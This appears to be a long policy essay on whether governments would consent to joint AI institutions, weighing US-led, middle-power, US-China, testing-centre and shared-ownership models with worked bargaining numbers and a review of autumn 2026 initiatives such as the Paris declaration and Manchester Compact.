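Voting rules, shared keys and review dates matter only if governments agree to set up an institution. Every state that could make it fail by staying out has to consent, and each will consent only if it expects to do better than its fallback. The earlier calculations left out part of that comparison, namely the speed, secrecy and freedom of action a state loses under shared control.

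In the main example, the leading state gets 70 alone and 80 in the project, so it joins only if it loses less than 10 from shared control. Suppose it loses 3 for each month it waits for its allies, and each of eight allies with access to the model adds a 1% chance of a leak, from which it would lose 50. With two months of waiting, its total expected loss would be about 9.9. The leader would then refuse almost any other concession, such as giving up the freedom to use the model in a war without asking.

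The partners can raise this limit if the supplier gives up part of its share. If shared control reduces the leader's payoff by 12, the surplus shrinks from 20 to 8, and Nash's formula gives the leader 86 (worth 74 to it after the loss) and the supplier 14. If the loss exceeds 20, no split can leave both partners better off than their fallbacks. A leader that fears a race will also accept more shared control. When the leader raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from one in eight to one in four, its fallback fell from 70 to 60. If it thought the joint project would avoid that danger, it would join for the same 80 as long as the loss from shared control was below 20.

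Joining has drawbacks for allies too. A supplier might have to drop its Chinese customers or follow American security rules, so what it gets from the project, minus those losses, must exceed its fallback of 10.

| Form | Whose consent it needs | What the leading state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| US-led project with votes for allies | The United States, its AI companies and the main chip suppliers | Speed, some secrecy and the last word on major decisions |
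| US-led project with consultation only | The same | Some secrecy |
| Project of middle powers | Its members, and in practice the United States while it controls the supply of AI chips | Customers, and some of its hold over allies |
| Body that includes the United States and China | Both, and eventually almost every other state | Its lead |
| Research or safety centre | Its members, and whoever controls access to the models | Very little |

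### Votes or consultation in an American-led project

MacAskill's plan limits the control the United States would lose by giving it a majority on ordinary decisions and letting allies veto only major ones. Its supporters want allies to share control for reasons beyond the chips they would contribute. Belfield argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology giant or a single state. An argument that Abecassis and colleagues make for their own middle-power project also applies here. A single state faces few internal checks if it decides to keep the technology to itself, whereas partners with different interests would find that harder to agree on.

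The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that an intergovernmental project could get started. The leaders, staff and investors of today's AI companies may resist it, and governments would have to raise enormous sums. Employing staff from many countries would make spying easier. He also notes that a joint project does not stop anyone else from building a rival. The Soviet Union set up its own satellite system, Intersputnik, as a rival to the joint satellite project Intelsat.

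His worry about spying is weaker than it sounds, because companies are not secure either. In 2024 Belfield reported that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Stopping a foreign state takes a higher level. A project protected by intelligence agencies might leak less than a company does now, even with nine governments involved. Companies' resistance is harder to overcome. MacAskill would hire them and let them buy equity, but a company that prefers to work alone can stall a project its government wants, as Dassault did with the European fighter.

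Belfield expects the United States to consult its allies but give them no votes. Suppose a joint project is worth 80 to the United States, less 9 if allies get votes or 2 if they are only consulted. It would then get 71 with votes and 78 with consultation. Both are better than the 70 it would get without its allies, so it would offer consultation first and concede votes only if they would otherwise refuse to join.

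The supplier gets 20 from joining if the leader keeps its word, but only 4 if the leader learns its methods and then drops it, as in the hold-up example. With a fallback of 10, the supplier does better by joining as long as it puts the chance that the leader keeps its word above 37.5%. That threshold is low, so a government with a poor fallback may well accept consultation rather than votes, even from a partner it half distrusts. The allies would get votes only if enough of them held out together, or if episodes like the Fable 5 shutdown pushed their trust below the threshold. Belfield's pilot project would lower the threshold further by letting allies risk a small contribution first.

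Belfield expected frontier training to become too expensive for all but the largest technology companies, which would give Washington a reason to pool resources with other states. American companies have raised the money without help from allied governments, which weakens this part of his case. He also wrote that his scenarios would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, and Anthropic now attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithms.

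The present US administration seems to value its freedom of action highly. In September 2026 President Trump posted that the only guardrails AI needs are "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Such a government would be reluctant to accept even an allied veto that was rarely used. It could still agree to consult allies, since the president would remain free to decide. But a project in which allies may only comment would barely meet MacAskill's definition of an international project, which requires meaningful oversight by several governments.

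### A project of middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways for a middle power to get frontier AI. It can buy access to closed American models, which the seller can cut off. It can use open models, which lag behind. It can back a national champion, but then each country pays for the same work separately. The fourth option is a multinational partnership, which they conclude is the only one that would reach the frontier and protect members' sovereignty at an affordable cost. They argue that the partners need not match American spending, at least in the short term. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the best models on much smaller budgets, and a public project could concentrate on promising research without having to please shareholders.

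Leicht thinks the low costs reported for Chinese models are wildly misleading because they cover only the final training run. Leicht's estimate of about $500 billion over four years covers the whole developer. Split among the most likely members, the European Union, Canada and Australia, that would be about half a percent of their combined GDP each year. They could afford it, but their present commitments are far below that. *Canada's AI Playbook* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that Meta alone is putting C$13 billion into one data centre in Alberta, while the Canadian government has committed C$2 billion.

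Leicht expects that, if everything went well, the project would have a rudimentary first model within months of the first data centres opening, a few months behind the leaders, and a frontier model within about two years of launch. The lead would last about three months unless the project also learned to sell its models and reinvest the proceeds. Its first customers would be governments and high-security businesses. Members might have to push their other companies to use the project's models, which would hurt those companies if the models were worse than American ones.

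The sharpest disagreement is about what members would have left if the project fell short. Abecassis and colleagues say the investment would still leave them with skilled people, good datasets and computing infrastructure. Leicht thinks a project that misses the frontier isn't worth pursuing as an answer to American control, because buying American models is cheaper as long as they are available, and if Washington restricts access to the best ones, a developer that copies the leaders from a few months behind will no longer be able to see the models it is copying.

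Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments see a 50% chance that Washington will withhold its best models and a 40% chance that the project will reach the frontier. By Leicht's logic, the project pays off only if both happen, a 20% chance. A $500 billion project is then worth starting only if a frontier model would be worth more than $2.5 trillion in that case, or about a tenth of the members' annual GDP. If the project left assets worth $150 billion whenever it did not pay off, that threshold would fall to $1.9 trillion. But if the chance of reaching the frontier were only 20%, the threshold would rise to almost $3.7 trillion, even counting those assets. The project's chance of reaching the frontier therefore matters more than the value of its leftover assets, and nobody has good evidence about that chance.

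Sharing control would also slow the middle powers down. Leicht proposes an organization that works like a private company, with each member appointing a senior "project czar" to deal with it. The czars' teams would have no part in the technical work. Countries outside the coalition could pay for access without getting full votes. Abecassis and colleagues also want the project's leaders to run its operations independently, with member states overseeing them. Both proposals aim to keep bureaucracy from slowing the work, but members would have to hand very large sums to people they cannot closely direct.

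Some governments would do better outside a joint project. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because Washington can offer them investment in data centres and exemptions from export controls. Their alternative to joining is the best separate deal they could get, and a rival project would improve that deal. Leicht adds that relations with Washington can deteriorate quickly, as Canada's have, and that a few more shutdowns might persuade these governments to join.

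### The coercion shield

The middle-power project would need about three million advanced chips, nearly all of them from American companies. Abecassis and colleagues assume in a note that members could keep buying them, and say that otherwise members would have to invest in their own semiconductor industry at the same time. The same memo puts the cost of bringing chipmaking back to the United States at more than $500 billion over 20 years, as much as Leicht's whole project would cost.

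Leicht thinks the United States could stop selling chips to the project, since it has restricted exports of frontier models and could easily restrict the chips used to build a rival. Leicht therefore proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would respond to a block on chip sales by withholding lithography machines and raw materials from the United States, and also memory chips if South Korea had joined.

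Leicht thinks this threat could work better than the usual proposals to use ASML as a weapon, because all the members would have agreed on it in advance and it would target Nvidia as well as the American government. Nvidia depends on factories full of ASML's machines, likes to have many customers, and has influence in Washington. The demand is also modest, because the United States would only have to let a sale go ahead. American officials who did not expect the project to succeed might tolerate it rather than risk their country's supply of chips.

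The threat deters Washington only if Washington believes it. Suppose the United States would gain 10 by stopping the project but lose 25 if the members retaliated. It would hold back if it put the chance of retaliation above 40%. If the project did well and looked like a serious rival, stopping it might be worth 20 to Washington, and the threshold would rise to 80%. The threat would therefore protect the project least when it most needed protection. Leicht likewise expects that American security agencies might press for a ban once the project began to succeed.

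Timing favours Washington, because a chip ban would stop deliveries to the project almost at once, whereas a halt in new lithography machines would affect American chipmakers only about a year later. In that year the United States could offer the Netherlands a separate deal, or cut off the light sources ASML gets from San Diego. The Netherlands would also bear most of the losses from withholding the machines, and it gave way on export controls when much less was at stake.

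Nvidia might also be a half-hearted ally. While chips are scarce, it could sell the project's share to other buyers, so only the threat to its own suppliers would give it a strong reason to lobby. Leicht admits that Nvidia's influence may not last and calls the shield a highly risky bet, but expects that without the shield, the project would collapse before it got its chips.

If the Dutch and their partners use their leverage this way, they can't also offer the same machines in return for guaranteed access to American models. Their fallback therefore includes whatever they could get in that trade. The project has to be better for them than managed dependence in which they use all their bargaining power, which is a higher standard than improving on the access they have today. Leicht thinks governments will choose managed dependence, with access deals and American investment, and will remain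 exposed to decisions made in Washington.

### A body that includes the United States and China

Bostrom considers it a remote prospect that the United States and China would both close their own projects in favour of a shared one. The best-developed proposal for a body with both would limit AI instead of building it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out how the two governments could lead a worldwide halt. (This is David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had no part in the middle-power memo.)

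The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit others with leverage over AI. The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a strict limit given that DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as much computing. Members would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Inspectors would track chips from the factory onwards, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

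The halt has to be global because anyone left out could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly everyone else by offering access to AI infrastructure and, where that fails, imposing sanctions.

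They acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead and that inspections might expose its secrets. Whether it would accept depends partly on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. In the earlier example, the leader has an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and a catastrophe leaves it with nothing. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the figure that Scher and colleagues use in their argument, racing is worth 72. The leader would then prefer racing to an equal treaty worth 50 unless the risk exceeded 37.5%. But this counts human extinction as no worse than coming second. If the leader valued catastrophe at minus 500, racing at the same 10% risk would be worth only 22, and it would sign. Leaders who agree about the odds could therefore still disagree about the treaty if they weigh the disaster differently.

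Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They also reject a joint project to build superintelligence, arguing that nobody, including an international body, knows how to make such a system safe. Belfield's plan includes agreements with adversaries only in the last of its five phases, after the allied project has absorbed the remaining frontier developers.

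Better algorithms make the halt harder to maintain. If algorithms keep improving at the rate cited earlier, a developer just under the limit could continue to train more capable models. The agreement therefore covers research as well as chips, although inspectors would find research much harder to detect than a data centre.

### A centre that trains no frontier models

A centre for research or testing passes the participation test most easily. It would hold no valuable weights, so members could share control of it without slowing anybody's development. If a trusted certificate made the leader's models worth 12 more, the leader would still gain after giving most of that to the inspectors.

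Such a centre is also cheap. The British AI Security Institute has a budget of about $80 million a year, eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press. Four years of that budget would cover less than a thousandth of the cost of Leicht's project. Belfield suggests that an international agency could grow out of the network of national safety institutes, first by testing models together and later by monitoring safeguards and inspecting data centres. The agency would also promote research and share benefits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear technology.

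Canada and Germany have already funded a shared AI institution, giving $300 million to LawZero, a centre in Canada where the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is working on AI that is safe by design, according to Open Canada's *Canada Can Become Critical to the World*. The article recommends that Canada choose a few things the world would hate to lose, as the Netherlands did with lithography, and proposes independent testing of AI as one of them. This comparison slightly overstates the leverage that testing would give Canada, because several countries could set up a good testing laboratory, while nobody can build one of ASML's lithography machines in a year.

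A testing centre depends on developers for access to their models. The National's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026), an opinion article, notes that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic left Britain's institute without access to its latest model for the first time. Such a centre would also leave its members with no model to run if Washington cut off American models again. Leicht considers research into new kinds of AI, including LawZero's, a reasonable part of a portfolio but unlikely to reach the frontier, because a developer with far more computing power would probably find a breakthrough first. A safety centre could succeed without reaching the frontier, so this objection applies only if governments treat the centre as a substitute for a model of their own.

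### Shares in private companies

Bostrom would let people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, instead of creating a new intergovernmental body. He calls this open global investment. In his main example, a single American company sells shares widely, even to China's government and citizens, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. The United States still regulates the company but promises not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

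He gives three reasons. Property law already exists and is known to work, whereas a new treaty organisation would be an experiment. Rich and powerful investors in many countries would have a personal interest in protecting the company from seizure. The plan also needs less political will than the others because it is close to what happens now. Chipmakers and several big technology companies already trade on stock exchanges.

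Bostrom also argues that wide shareholding would be fairer than an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If the United States owned a project and all its citizens had equal stakes, 4.2% of the world's people would hold everything, giving a coefficient of 0.96. World share ownership has a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92. The gap is small, and he accepts that people in poor countries would own very little, but he says they would have even less under most realistic alternatives.

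Owning shares can give little control when a company issues classes with different voting rights. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote and special shares carry 1,000. If the founders held 10 special shares and everyone else held 990 ordinary ones, the founders would have 1% of the profits and 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, and suggests restricting the special shares to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI. In a footnote, he adds that the United States could use these shares as a bargaining chip with countries whose help it wants on export controls.

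The main weakness is that the host government can still decide who uses the product, as Bostrom acknowledges. An investor in London who owned part of Anthropic on 12 June 2026 would have lost access to the model despite keeping the shares. Bostrom suggests putting some data centres abroad and letting a group of countries shut down the American ones if Washington seized the company. But such a clause might not cover a ban on sales, since a ban is not a seizure. American law also lets the government screen foreign investments and limit their voting rights.

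This arrangement would require little of the United States, which would give up some options for taking over AI companies but keep its regulators, export controls and access to the technology. Allies would get a share of the profits and a minor say in the company. That might satisfy a country that mainly worries about missing out on the wealth, but it would do little for one that fears being cut off from the technology.

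### What governments did in autumn 2026

Between September and early December 2026, governments moved towards shared rules and hardly at all towards joint development.

| Date in 2026 | Initiative | Who took part | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Testing, incident reports, a possible international institution |
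| 29 October | Investment in Cohere | Canada, alongside private investors | Up to C$1.6 billion for one AI company |
| 9 November | Paris declaration | Six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups | Common methods for evaluating frontier models |
| 12 November | Statement of intent | Britain and Norway | Computing infrastructure, model testing, defence AI |
| 30 November | Manchester Compact | Britain, as a proposal to the G20 | Human control, disclosure, independent checks |

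Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the September call, which has 22 signatories. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain thresholds. It does not mention building anything jointly. That omission is notable because the signatories include the leaders of Canada and Australia and the president of the European Commission, who represent the three core members of Leicht's coalition. The leaders of Germany and the Netherlands also signed.

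Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that he wanted the United States and China to join. The organisers of the call for international oversight chose not to ask for a slowdown, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). They asked as little of signatories as they could, but the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first to sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The call is not binding and sets no thresholds.

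France signed the Paris declaration seven weeks later, with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that signed. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of test methods and results. American companies signed although their government did not. The US government had already asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from Britain's testers, which weakens the American companies' promise.

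Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to sign his Manchester Compact at their summit in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, sets out four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and the public should be confident that AI serves good ends. Burnham also offered other countries help from the AI Security Institute. The compact would be a set of rules. Because the G20 includes both the United States and China, it could become the first agreement on frontier AI to cover both. Britain will need the consent of the US president, who said in September that he saw no need for outside guardrails.

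The British and Norwegian ministers went a little further. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* commits them to explore shared computing infrastructure and look for opportunities to develop and test military AI together. Any joint development would be of defence tools rather than a frontier model, and the statement is not binding. Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the two governments aim to follow it with a memorandum of understanding.

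Canada has talked most about coalitions. The Council on Foreign Relations describes its policy as building its own capacity, passing laws against particular harms and forming coalitions issue by issue, which Prime Minister Mark Carney calls "variable geometry". This fits the participation condition well, since each country joins only the coalitions that suit it, but it fits badly with a frontier project, which needs the same members to keep paying for years. In September Carney also urged the United States, China and France to work with Canada on AI, but he was asking for regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*.

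The nearest thing to joint development is Cohere, Canada's leading AI developer, which announced in April that it would merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha. On 29 October, as he welcomed European Union leaders to Montreal, Carney said his government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere and called the merger an example of what Canada and Europe could build together. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* reports that Canada is investing on commercial terms alongside Nvidia, the telecoms company Bell and Germany's Schwarz Group, and that Cohere will remain Canadian.

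The government would own about 4% of the company at the C$36 billion valuation given in BetaKit's *Canada's new national security strategy puts tech front and centre*. This fits Bostrom's model better than MacAskill's or Leicht's, because the investors get shares and no group of governments oversees the work. Canada's money would cover less than half a percent of the $500 billion that Leicht thinks a frontier project would cost.
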